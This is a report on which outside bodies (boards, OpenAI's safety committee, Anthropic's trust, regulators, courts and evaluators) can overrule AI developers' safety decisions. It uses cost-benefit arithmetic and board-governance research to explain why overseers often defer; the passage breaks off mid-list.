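# When boards, regulators and other outside bodies overrule AI developers on safety

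## Who can overrule an AI developer's safety decision?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, decide for themselves, at least at first, whether a model is safe. Their staff test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it acts outside its instructions. Managers read the results and choose whether to release the model, release it with safeguards, keep it inside the company or hold it back. Many developers have a *safety framework*, a published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that final authority under these policies typically rests with the company's executives.

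Boards of directors, certain government departments and judges can overrule an AI developer's executives on a safety decision, though their powers differ a good deal.

Suppose a developer trains a model that turns out to be good at finding security flaws in software, and its managers release it behind a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks. They have made a *safety decision*, a choice to train, test, use internally, release, restrict or withdraw a model in view of its risks. A week later, a security researcher shows that a small change of wording gets past the filter. Her demonstration is a *trigger*, the event or piece of evidence that leads an overseer to act. A member of the company's board who works full-time elsewhere reads about it. He is an *external overseer*, any person or body outside the management team that made the decision. When he formally asks the chief executive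 for the test results, he makes an *intervention*, an act by an overseer that changes, or tries to change, a safety decision.

This report counts a company's own board as external because directors have a separate job from managers, even though managers often sit on the board. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, are both directors, for example. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the ordinary arrangement, in which the board chooses the leadership team and oversees it. If the report treated the board and management as one, it could not ask whether a board tests management's judgment or simply accepts it.

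### The ladder of interventions

Interventions run from mild to drastic, in roughly this order:

1. Request information: which tests did the developer run, and what did they show?
2. Ask for more evidence, such as further tests or a check by outsiders.
3. Delay the decision until the evidence arrives.
4. Impose conditions, for example release only to vetted customers.
5. Halt a training run, internal use or a release, or withdraw a model that is already out.
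6. Remove the executives responsible.
7. Fine the company.

*Stop authority* is the power to stop an AI developer from going ahead, rather than only advise it to stop. An overseer who can insist on a delay has a temporary form of this authority.

Fines fit badly at the top, so they have their own column here. A fine usually comes after the decision, it leaves the model in place, and its force depends on its size. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, allows up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues add that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's newsletter commentary on the company's share prospectus. That is about $1 million every eight minutes. The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines, up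 to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, which had $35 billion of revenue over the twelve months to September 2026, 3% would be a little over $1 billion.

| Overseer | Highest rung, fines aside | Power to fine | Where the power comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board of OpenAI | Remove executives | No | Corporate law |
| Safety and Security Committee (SSC), part of the OpenAI nonprofit's board | Halt a release | No | OpenAI's own rules and its 2025 commitments to two attorneys general |
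| Board of Anthropic | Remove executives | No | Corporate law |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body outside Anthropic's board | Remove directors, whose successors could then remove executives | No | A special class of Anthropic stock |
| Board of Alphabet, Google's parent | Remove executives | No | Corporate law |
| Board of Meta | Remove executives | No | Corporate law |
| Board of SpaceX, xAI's parent | Remove executives | No | Corporate law |
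| European Commission | Withdraw a model from the EU market | Yes | The AI Act |
| US Commerce Department | Halt or withdraw | Yes | Export-control law |
| State attorneys general | Impose conditions by agreement; halt through a court | Yes, through a court | Charity law, consumer law and AI statutes such as SB 53 |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency | Halt or withdraw, by order or settlement | Mostly for breach of an earlier order or rule | The ban on unfair and deceptive practices |
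| Courts | Halt or withdraw, by injunction | Yes, along with damages | A case that somebody else brings |

### Boards and the bodies beside them

Among the bodies that developers set up themselves, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the most explicit authority to stop a release. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, finished her review of OpenAI's plan to put its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the terms she obtained in return for not objecting. The SSC can require safeguards, up to and including halting a release, even when the applicable risk thresholds would permit it. The committee remains part of the nonprofit, which appoints and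 removes the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not join the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the information directors regularly get.

That wording is strong, but it covers only a halt to a *release*. It also gives the committee oversight of model development, but doesn't mention halting a training run or use inside OpenAI. The omission matters because a model can do damage before any customer sees it. In an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel may have one of the most* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter described the power more softly, as an ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". Unlike a requirement, a request depends on management agreeing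 to it.

The LTBT is further removed from decisions about any particular model. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and their stock lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors. They cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes their right to advance notice of certain key board actions. Under Anthropic's 2025 framework, the trust also received reports on what models could do and how well the safeguards worked. But to stop a release, trustees would have to persuade the directors, or replace them and wait for the new ones to act, which looks slow when management can approve a release in days.

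The trust also shares power with the founders. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the ownership plan that accompanies Anthropic's public share sale gives the seven co-founders a combined 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the trust keeps its hold on the board majority. On thezvi's reading of the filing for the sale, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, which he considers a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The board does now have a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

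The directors of Google, Meta and xAI have the same legal power to dismiss a chief executive, but how much that power matters depends on who can dismiss the directors. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive, chairs its board and holds a majority of the votes, so he could soon replace a board that removed him. Alphabet's two founders sit on its board and hold roughly half the votes between them, although neither is its chief executive. xAI became part of Elon Musk's SpaceX in 2026, and SpaceX's share sale concentrated power with Musk, according to a passing mention in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC' to promote public*. The board's power to remove executives is therefore close to a formality at Meta and xAI.

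### Governments and courts

Public overseers mostly rely on laws written for other purposes. The main exception is the European Commission. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and call for safeguards or for the model's restriction, withdrawal or recall. It can fine developers that refuse. These enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026.

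The US Commerce Department controls exports of sensitive technology, and in June 2026 it used that authority to issue an order that led Anthropic to withdraw a model. The FTC has no general mandate over AI safety, but it can act when a company misleads or unfairly harms consumers, and it can require the company to delete a model as part of the remedy. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition algorithms that the company had built with users' pictures.

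State attorneys general have unusual power over OpenAI. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and because OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit everyone, the Delaware Department of Justice describes those beneficiaries as "all of humanity". In practice, Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings had leverage because OpenAI wanted to reorganise and she could object. An attorney general who wants to stop a release when the company needs nothing from her has to go to court.

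Judges can order almost anything on the ladder except the choice of a new chief executive, but only after someone sues. A typical case is the wrongful-death suit O'Brien mentions, which two California parents brought against OpenAI after their teenage son, who had had long conversations with ChatGPT, killed himself. Such suits come long after the safety decision, when the harm has already happened.

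### Evaluators can test and publish

Several of the organisations that know most about dangerous model capabilities are missing from the table because they cannot order a developer to do anything. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research body inside the British government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department. METR is a nonprofit that measures the length and difficulty of tasks AI systems can complete on their own. All three test models, sometimes before release, and publish findings.

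Outside evaluators cannot block a release themselves because they depend on the developer for early access to a model and for knowledge of its safeguards, and the developer usually gives both voluntarily. No statute requires their approval before a model is released, whereas a new airliner needs a certificate before it can enter service. An evaluator who objects can tell the company, the government or the public, but somebody else has to act on the objection.

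Outside evaluators are not even guaranteed the freedom to publish their findings. Stelling and colleagues checked twelve developers' frameworks for a commitment to let them write their reports independently and without suppression, and all twelve scored zero. No developer scored above 25% on letting third parties vet or contribute to its testing methods. Anthropic has since agreed to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company, though according to thezvi it will not slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too. Embedded evaluators should see more, and sooner, but they still could not stop a release.

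Evaluators' findings can prompt others to act. CAISI is the most interesting case because it sits in the same department as the officials who administer export controls. A worrying test result could reach those officials easily, but they would have to issue the order.

### What the developers' own frameworks provide

The twelve-company assessment is the most systematic evidence on whether developers have given anyone outside management a say. Researchers at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, assessed the companies that had promised safety frameworks at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit and then published them. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it contains nothing on the subject, 25% for a partial treatment with sparse detail, and so on up to 100%. The 780 scores cover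 four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. One researcher scored governance and another scored the rest, then two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

The paper came out in December 2025, and the scores here are from its 2026 revision. Anthropic scores highest overall, at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. The median is 18%, and Cohere comes last with 8%. The median for governance alone is 20%, but a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every governance criterion would score 75%. That gap is wider than in any of the other three areas. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance scores may be low because AI developers haven't adopted practices they could borrow from other industries, such as the board risk committees and internal audit that banks and airlines developed long ago.

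One of the two criteria that bear directly on overruling is whether the board has a committee that oversees risk. OpenAI scores 90% because its framework provides for review by the Safety and Security Committee and lets the board "reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action". Naver, a South Korean internet company, also scores 90% because its board or risk committee makes the final decision. Anthropic scores 25% because its board approved the policy and received reports, but its framework named no risk committee. The other nine companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, score 10% or less.

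The other criterion is whether any body outside the board has an oversight role. Anthropic scores 75% for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, Google DeepMind scores 10% for a reference to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", and the remaining ten companies score zero. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils. Version 3.0 replaces them with "appropriate governance function", so an outsider can no longer tell from the document who might object to a release.

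These numbers measure what companies have written down, as the researchers acknowledge. A company may do more in private than it publishes, or less. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card despite a commitment to share evaluation results. Naver scores 90% on this measure but 10% overall, and the researchers suggest that companies behind the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to publish. The paper also discloses a conflict of interest, since SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that ranks third. The low scores of Google, Meta and xAI are good evidence that these companies have not publicly promised a board-level check on releases, but much weaker evidence about what their directors discuss.

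A developer can also rewrite the framework that overseers use to check its decisions. The assessment covers Anthropic's policy of May 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with a version that no longer contains a commitment to pause unilaterally, and published its reasons at length.

### Powers on paper and powers in use

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a sharp critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that the company's 2025 commitments could be a very big deal if board members take them seriously, or could "just be the words on paper". The same doubt applies to most entries in the table.

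The legal power to remove executives has had one prominent use, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The dismissal lasted five days. Altman returned after what TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* describes as a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI staff, and two of the directors who had fired him resigned.

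Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has ever halted a release or required changes to one. Kolter declined to say, because the committee's proceedings are confidential. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has used its power to appoint directors. Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's arrival gave trust-appointed directors a majority on the board, but appointing a director does not in itself block a model.

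The attorneys general have a clearer record. Jennings acted after news broke in autumn 2024 that OpenAI meant to restructure. Under pressure from her and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, OpenAI gave up a plan to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Jennings then attached conditions to the replacement plan. She changed who controls the company's safety decisions but did not overrule any individual decision. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order did apply to a particular model, but it relied on export controls rather than any law on AI safety.

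## Why might an overseer with the power to intervene hold back?

An overseer who cares about safety and has the authority to stop a release can still be right to let it go ahead, because halting a safe model costs money and the overseer rarely knows that a model is unsafe. Letting a release go ahead is *deference* only if the overseer accepts management's judgment without testing it independently, whether or not the model turns out to be safe.

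Outsiders can't easily tell which has happened, because the release goes ahead either way. It helps to start with a rule for when an overseer should act, then ask what might keep real overseers from following it.

### When is intervention worth its cost?

On a simple cost-benefit view, an overseer should intervene if

**p × r × L > C**

Here p is the probability that the decision is unsafe, given what the overseer has seen. L is the loss if it is unsafe, r is the share of that loss that intervention would avert, and C is the cost of intervening, such as revenue lost during a delay. The overseer should therefore act once p exceeds C ÷ (r × L).

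Suppose, for illustration, that halting a release costs $100 million, that an unsafe release would do $10 billion of damage, and that a halt would prevent half of that damage. Halting is then worth its cost if the probability that the release is unsafe exceeds a threshold of $100 million ÷ $5 billion, or 2%.

Before any test results arrive, the overseer thinks there is a 0.5% chance that the release is unsafe, which is odds of 1 to 199. When a worrying result comes in, the overseer updates those odds with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence. The rule multiplies the odds by how many times more likely the result is if the release is unsafe than if it is safe. If the result is four times as likely, the odds become 4 to 199, or about 1.97%, which is just below the level at which the overseer would act, so it waits. If the result is ten times as likely,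 the probability rises to about 4.8%, and the overseer acts.

Now suppose the overseer bears the full cost of a halt but only a tenth of the damage from an unsafe release, because the rest falls on strangers. It counts the loss as $1 billion, so its threshold for halting rises to 20%. To raise its estimate of the risk from 0.5% to 20%, it needs evidence that is about 50 times more likely if the release is unsafe than if it is safe.

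| How much likelier the evidence is if the release is unsafe | Probability that it is unsafe | Overseer who feels the whole loss | Overseer who feels a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence yet | 0.5% | Waits | Waits |
| 4 times | 1.97% | Waits | Waits |
| 10 times | 4.8% | Acts | Waits |
| 50 times | 20.1% | Acts | Acts |

At 4.8%, a halt would cost $100 million and avert about $239 million of expected damage. An overseer who bears only a tenth of the loss counts just $24 million of that damage, which is less than the cost of the halt, so it waits for stronger evidence. Few laboratory tests provide evidence that clear, so in practice it may wait for a *visible failure*, meaning harm or loss of control that people outside the company can observe.

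Waiting for better evidence can also raise the standard of evidence an overseer needs, because r, the share of the loss that a halt would avert, usually falls while the evidence improves. If a model has been on sale for a month and a halt would now avert only a tenth of the loss, the threshold rises from 2% to 10%, even for an overseer who bears the whole loss.

Milder interventions are much easier to justify. Suppose asking for the test results costs $1 million of staff time, and whatever follows from the answers averts a tenth of the loss on average. The threshold would then be 0.1%, so the overseer should ask even before it has seen anything worrying.

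The rule's weakness is that nobody knows p. For a model more capable than any before it, the starting probability is mostly a guess, and a small change in that guess can change the decision. If the overseer starts at 1% instead of 0.5%, the evidence that was four times likelier raises the probability to 3.9%, and the overseer acts. Two careful directors can therefore read the same test report and disagree about a halt because their starting estimates differed by half a percentage point.

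The rule also assumes that the overseer must decide immediately, when it might learn something by letting management go ahead. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, describe a model by Dominguez-Martinez and colleagues in which a board sometimes does best to let a chief executive pursue a losing project, because the result shows how good he is. That makes sense for a new product line that can lose only a known sum, but much less for a release that might do irreversible damage.

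### Whose loss does the overseer count?

Economists usually begin with the *principal-agent problem*, in which one person, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, but wants something different and knows more about what is going on. In a company, shareholders are the principals and managers are their agents. Adam Smith complained in 1776 that directors could not be expected to watch over other people's money with an owner's "anxious vigilance".

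Shareholders in a large company are too scattered and too poorly informed to supervise managers, and each would rather leave the work to the others. Hermalin and Weisbach (2003), in *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, treat boards, which supervise managers on shareholders' behalf, as a partial answer to this problem. But directors are also agents with mixed motives. An outside director gains from a reputation as an expert monitor, but may also gain from a reputation for not making trouble for chief executives.

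The standard remedy is to bring directors' interests closer to those of shareholders, for example by paying them in shares. For AI safety, this fixes only part of the problem. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients bear most of the harm, while the developer loses only what courts and regulators make it pay and the revenue from customers who leave. A director who is perfectly loyal to shareholders would still count only the company's losses. OpenAI's commitment that its directors will consider only the mission on safety questions is meant to change whose interests they serve, but it may not make them act as if they bore the whole loss themselves.

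An overseer can also intervene too readily. An official who feels all of the damage but only a tenth of the cost of a halt has a threshold of 0.2%, and would block the release in the example even with no evidence against it. Developers who complain about overcautious regulators have this case in mind, and by this arithmetic they are right if the official really does feel so little of the cost.

### A chief executive who is hard to replace

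The rule takes p as given, but overseers have to find things out, and some boards stop trying. Hermalin and Weisbach had earlier built a model of how this happens, in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998). It runs as follows:

1. The company's results tell the board something about the chief executive's ability.
2. The board replaces him, or bargains with him over his pay and over who sits on the board.
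3. The board decides whether to pay for another piece of evidence about his ability. A more independent board is more inclined to do so.
4. The board keeps or replaces him in light of what it has learned.

The chief executive wants a less independent board because he enjoys his job and more evidence can only raise the risk that he loses it. Good results make him a "rare commodity", which lets him bargain for such a board.

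A successful chief executive could bargain for more money instead, and he does get some, but directors give way more readily on independence. Adams and colleagues explain that directors regard their present level of independence as the best one. A small move away from it makes almost no difference to them, much as a step away from the top of a rounded hill loses almost no height, whereas an extra dollar of pay costs a full dollar. Repeated over the years, this bargaining leaves the chief executive with a board that rarely checks on him. As expected, Graham, Kim and Leary (2017), in *CEO Power and Board Dynamics*, found that board independence in US companies between 1918 and 2011 declined as a chief executive's tenure lengthened.

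In the worked example, a board like this stays at 0.5% because it never pays for the test that could change that figure. The board might follow the rule faithfully and never intervene.

A board that holds back isn't necessarily failing. In the model, a chief executive with a strong record needs less checking, so the board saves the expense. Adams and colleagues also warn against assuming that a weak-looking board is a mistake, because competition should weed out arrangements that cost companies money for no good reason. This defence is weakest on safety, because competitive pressure comes from losses a company bears itself, and a board that overlooks harm to people outside the company may cost it nothing for years.

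The model assumes a chief executive whose ability is uncertain, a board that can learn about it from past results, and real bargaining over board seats. It fits AI developers well in one respect, because their leaders can be very hard to replace, as OpenAI's board found with Sam Altman.

The bargaining account of board seats fits AI developers badly in other respects. A run of profitable releases shows that the chief executive can build and sell models, but it is much weaker evidence that the next model, with new abilities, is safe, which is what a safety overseer most needs to know. A board that relaxes as revenue grows is therefore relying on the wrong evidence. The heads of AI developers also don't all bargain over board seats in this way. Mark Zuckerberg hardly needs to because of his voting power at Meta, while Dario Amodei should have less to bargain with because of the Long-Term Benefit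 Trust's power over Anthropic's board.

Adams and colleagues limit their survey to listed companies, partly because data on other boards are hard to get. They say the literature on nonprofit boards is less developed, so it is less useful for understanding a body like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

### What a director risks by speaking up

Even directors who have looked at the evidence may keep it to themselves. Suppose two directors each hold a separate piece of evidence that is four times as likely if the release is unsafe as if it is safe. Each alone puts the risk at 1.97%, just under the 2% threshold, and waits. If they compared notes, and the two pieces were independent, the combined evidence would be 16 times as likely if the release is unsafe, and they would put the risk at about 7.4%.

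*Board effectiveness and board dissent* (Warther, 1998) models why directors might not oppose a chief executive. The board in the model has two members, each with private information about management, and the chief executive can eject a director who opposes him. A director who voices doubts and finds that her colleague doesn't share them may lose her seat. Directors therefore hesitate to object, and votes are often unanimous in management's favour. So a board's unanimous approval of a release may not mean that every director was free of doubts.

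As a second illustration, suppose such a director expects to gain $1 million if she raises her doubts and wins, in shares that keep their value and a reputation for good judgment. If she raises them and loses, she gives up $2 million in fees and future appointments. She expects to gain by speaking only if she thinks the chance of winning is above two-thirds. The model's danger matters to this calculation only if it changes how her colleagues respond. A public failure might persuade her to speak even if she learns nothing new from it, because she would then expect the others to back her.

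*A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover* (Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu, 2012) models how boards of more than two directors decide whether to fire a chief executive. Each director receives a private signal about him, and the directors discuss him before they vote. He may find out who criticised him in the discussion. Directors who vote against him and lose are penalised, but all the directors lose money on their shares if a bad chief executive stays. Without the penalty, they would report their signals honestly and vote on what they know, but if it is large enough, the board keeps him even when most directors privately think he is bad.

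Their most interesting result for safety is that good public news can make directors less willing to vote on their private doubts, because each expects the others to side with management. Bad public news makes them more willing. At an AI developer, a popular product and fast-growing revenue could make a director who has seen a troubling test result less willing to vote on that concern.

In a version with two rounds of voting, some boards wait until large losses are public before they act, although acting earlier would have saved money. Boards whose members have more to lose from a bad chief executive, relative to the price of dissent, act sooner. (A board can have more innocent reasons to wait, too. Adams and colleagues describe a model by Hirshleifer and Thakor in which a vigilant board holds back to see whether a takeover bid arrives, because the bidder may know something the directors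 don't.)

These models are mainly about dismissing a chief executive, but most safety decisions are about a product. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu argue that their reasoning also applies to other yes-or-no decisions, such as a takeover, if management punishes dissenters less when they are in the majority. That assumption seems doubtful for OpenAI, where two of the directors who voted with the majority to dismiss Altman later resigned.

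In the models, a director's shares also make her more willing to intervene. This makes sense when the danger is a bad chief executive who ruins the company, because the shares fall with it. But when the danger is to outsiders, a halt may hurt the share price more than a risky release does, so a large shareholding could make a director less willing to object. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake, so they have no financial reason to stay quiet or to speak up. They would have to act out of conviction or concern for their reputations, and neither appears in the model in that form.

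Officials are in a different position because a chief executive can't remove them from office. It would help if directors agreed, before testing began, on which results would halt a release, so that none of them had to be the first to object.

### Why a watchful board may hear less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, working paper 2005, journal article 2007) gives a reason for caution about making boards more independent in the hope of safer decisions. A board both advises the chief executive and monitors him, and it depends on him for information in both roles. If he tells the directors more, he gets better advice but also makes it easier for them to overrule him.

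In their model, a company must choose a project. The chief executive knows which set of projects is worth considering. The directors have the expertise to find the best project in that set, but only if they know which set it is. Sometimes they find out for themselves, and otherwise they learn it only if he tells them. He prefers a somewhat different project from the one that is best for shareholders, and he values control for its own sake. After he has had the chance to tell them, the directors decide how hard to monitor. They choose the project if monitoring succeeds, and he chooses with their advice if it fails.

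An informed board monitors harder, because taking control is worth more to directors who know what to do with it. The chief executive sees this coming, and he shares what he knows only if

**v₀ − v₁ ≥ I × v₁ × (b − v₁)**

v₀ is his uncertainty about the best project without informed advice, and v₁ is what remains of it with that advice. I is the board's independence, from 0 to 1, and b is the value he puts on control. The left side is what he gains from better advice. On the right, I × v₁ is the extra chance that the board overrules him once it is informed, and b − v₁ is what he loses if it does, since a well-informed decision by the board is at least some consolation.

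He tells the board everything if its independence is at or below a certain cutoff, and nothing if it is above. Suppose the project he wants is 0.05 away from the shareholders' choice, on a scale where the best project lies between 0 and 1, and b is 8. The cutoff is then an independence of about 0.53. If he is the board's only source of information, even a fully independent board overrules him about a quarter as often as a board at the cutoff would.

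Shareholders may prefer a friendlier board because the chief executive will talk to it. They can also have one board advise and another monitor, as Germany does with its management and supervisory boards. The chief executive will then speak freely to his advisers but may still keep things from the supervisors. Adams and Ferreira conclude that more independence will not improve governance unless directors also get better access to information.

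The argument works only if the chief executive controls what the board learns, he wants its advice, and the board can't simply punish him for silence. Adams and Ferreira reason that the board can't punish him because directors spend too little time at the company to know what to ask for.

AI developers meet these conditions only in part. If a company's safety framework lists the tests it will run, directors can see which results should exist and know what to ask for. The chief executive is also not the only source of information, since staff run the tests and outside evaluators sometimes repeat them. And he may want little advice from directors on a highly technical question about a model's abilities. If so, the left side of the condition is close to zero, and he has a reason to keep quiet even with a fairly friendly board.

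The same goes for regulators. A developer gets little useful advice from the European Commission, so it is unlikely to volunteer much that it would rather keep private. The Commission's legal power to demand documents therefore matters.

The theory may fit outside evaluators better than boards. A developer benefits when skilled outsiders find flaws in its model, but the more their findings lead to halts and orders, the less it gains from letting them in. This problem is especially acute for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation because it is so close to the officials who administer export controls.

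## How often do company boards overrule management, and what prompts them?

Recorded votes against management are rare in both Israel and China, where researchers have obtained boards' records. That is expected, given directors' many reasons to keep quiet. But it is hard to tell from these votes how often boards overrule management, because a director can get her way without voting against anyone, and a board can push out a chief executive without announcing it.

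The research is mostly about budgets, contracts, accounts and dismissals. None of the studies below counts decisions to hold back a dangerous product, so they apply to safety only by analogy. Those on corporate misconduct come closest.

### Votes against management

Most researchers have to infer what boards do from outside. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013), in *What do boards really do?*, used the minutes of 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings at eleven companies in which the Israeli government holds a large stake. The minutes record what everyone said, and cover one year for each company between 2007 and 2009. Miriam Schwartz-Ziv read them all and coded 2,459 issues, meaning decisions or updates. For each, she noted whether the board followed the chief executive's proposal, changed it, asked for more information or was shown an alternative.

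Boards rejected all or part of a proposal about one time in forty. They had more than one option to choose from in only 1% of decisions.

| What the board did | How often |
|---|---|
| Voted against management's proposal | 0.9% of decisions |
| Approved only part of it | 1.5% of decisions |
| Made a small change on its own initiative | 4.7% of issues |
| Took a major part in shaping the outcome | 3.4% of issues |
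| Asked for more information or a later update | 8% of issues |
| Did at least one of these things | 19.2% of issues, 63% of meetings |

Boards refused management less often on business issues (1%) than on personnel and benefits (4.5%). Some big decisions never reached a vote. When one company lost a major strategic partner, its chief executive kept the board informed while he negotiated with possible replacements, but he picked one himself and told the directors afterwards. They voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later.

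Such agreement fits Warther's model of directors who fear ejection less well than Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach suggest. Government ministers appoint these directors, and the chief executive may not even sit on the board, so he could hardly eject a critic. Something else must have kept dissenting votes down. Perhaps the directors mostly agreed with him, knew too little to argue, or thought the $185 to $350 they received per meeting was too little to justify a fight.

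The sample is small and unusual. The Israeli government wholly owned nine of the eleven companies, and Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with more money at stake to be more active. The minutes also don't record what directors and chief executives said to each other outside meetings.

The sample from China is much larger, because since 2004 its securities regulator has required listed companies to disclose how independent directors vote. Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, collected every proposal from 2004 to 2012 on which at least one independent director abstained or voted against. They found 859 such proposals, at 609 meetings. They estimate that these meetings made up about 0.6% of all board meetings and that 3% of listed companies were affected in an average year. If boards considered 3.6 proposals per meeting, as in a survey they cite,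 that would be roughly one proposal in 400.

In about two-thirds of these cases, a single director objected, and 92% of the contested proposals passed. Only about 70 failed in nine years, in a stock market that had almost 2,500 companies by the end of the period.

Dissent still had consequences, because it was public. Share prices fell by 2.0% to 2.6% on average around the announcement, banks lent the companies less afterwards, and the regulator almost always opened an investigation. A lone director usually couldn't stop a proposal, but she could alert outsiders with more power over the company. In the United States and other major markets, companies don't publish directors' votes, so a dissenter there would have to alert them another way.

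Jiang and colleagues are cautious about applying their results outside China. Many Chinese companies have a controlling shareholder, often the state, and the researchers suggest that a culture of consensus may help explain why dissent is rare.

### Objections settled before the vote

A low count of "no" votes may mean that directors raise their doubts early and management revises the proposal to address them before the vote.

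The Israeli minutes partly support this. Disagreement was common in discussion, but directors who had argued against a proposal often ended up voting with the majority. At two of the companies, the board thought the chief executive's annual budget needed large cuts. One board made its chief executive draw up a smaller budget. The other approved the original figures after its chief executive said he regarded the board's interference as close to a vote of no confidence. A tally of votes would show the second board as content, although its directors had dropped their objection under pressure.

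Chinese data also provide weak evidence that managers avoid making proposals they expect the board to reject. Independent directors in China can serve at most two three-year terms. First-term directors need management's goodwill to get a second term, and their odds of dissenting are about 20% lower than those of second-term colleagues voting on the same proposal. But when Jiang and colleagues compare directors across different companies, the gap disappears and even reverses slightly. They attribute this to managers holding back doubtful proposals when the board seems ready for a confrontation. If so, a tough board might record few "no" votes because it rarely receives proposals it would reject. However, the researchers infer that managers hold back proposals from the difference between the two comparisons, and did not observe any withdrawn proposals.

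So votes understate what boards achieve, but boards probably still don't challenge management often. The Israeli boards left about four in five issues exactly as management presented them, even when every question, amendment and refusal is counted. They were most active on audits, contracts and personnel. As an example of a major initiative, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach describe a board that spent two meetings discussing which employees should get a company car. Only 1% of the issues concerned strategy.

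Boards that asked management for information often delayed a decision without changing the outcome. When one chief executive proposed an expensive early-retirement plan, his board asked how the company would choose who could leave and whom it would hire to replace them. He brought the answers to the next meeting, and the board approved the plan. A board at another company deferred to management and approved a similar plan almost at once, based on a single cost figure whose assumptions the chief executive hadn't explained.

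### What gets a chief executive dismissed

Dismissals are easier to observe than objections in a meeting, but companies disguise them too. Four of the eleven Israeli companies replaced or were replacing their chief executive during the year the minutes cover. In at least two cases, the board forced a departure that could have passed for voluntary.

One of these chief executives was good at launching projects and finding money for them, but worse at daily operations and relations with staff. The operational figures got so bad that he stopped reporting them to the board. After many months the directors agreed among themselves that he was wrong for the job, and some of them told him so. He found a job elsewhere, and the company publicly thanked him. Adams and Ferreira's theory would predict this silence from a chief executive whose information could only count against him.

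Boards rarely fire chief executives openly. Lucian Taylor, a finance professor, told The Fiscal Times (*The Cost of Entrenchment*, 2011) that about 2% of chief executives at Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue, lose their jobs this way each year. He added that nobody had a benchmark for whether that was too few. Taylor's *Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010) constructs one by modeling a board that learns about its chief executive from the company's results and fires him when the expected gain exceeds the cost. The model matches the actual firing rate only if boards behave as though replacing a chief executive costs shareholders at least $200 million.

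Some of that cost is real, such as severance pay, but Taylor attributes most of it to entrenchment, meaning that directors are reluctant to fire a chief executive even when shareholders would gain. He estimates that shareholder value would rise by 3% if directors stopped treating dismissal as so costly.

The $200 million is the value that makes Taylor's model fit, and nobody has observed a company paying it. It would be too high if researchers had missed many of the firings, or if replacing a chief executive did more real damage than Taylor assumes. Nickerson (2013), in *A Structural Estimation of the Cost of Suboptimal Matching*, estimates that replacing a chief executive costs 20% of the median company's annual earnings, and finds that earnings visibly drop when companies do so.

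*Performance-induced CEO turnover* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2021) examines how many chief executive departures would not have happened if the company had done well. Its sample covers 2,977 US companies and 2,727 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2011. Earlier researchers classed 13% to 21% of departures as forced, based on press reports, timing and the chief executive's age. They usually counted departures near retirement age as voluntary.

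Their simpler method runs as follows:

1. Rank companies by how their shares performed against their industry.
2. Take the departure rate in the top tenth, about 8% a year, as the rate at which people leave for reasons unconnected with performance.
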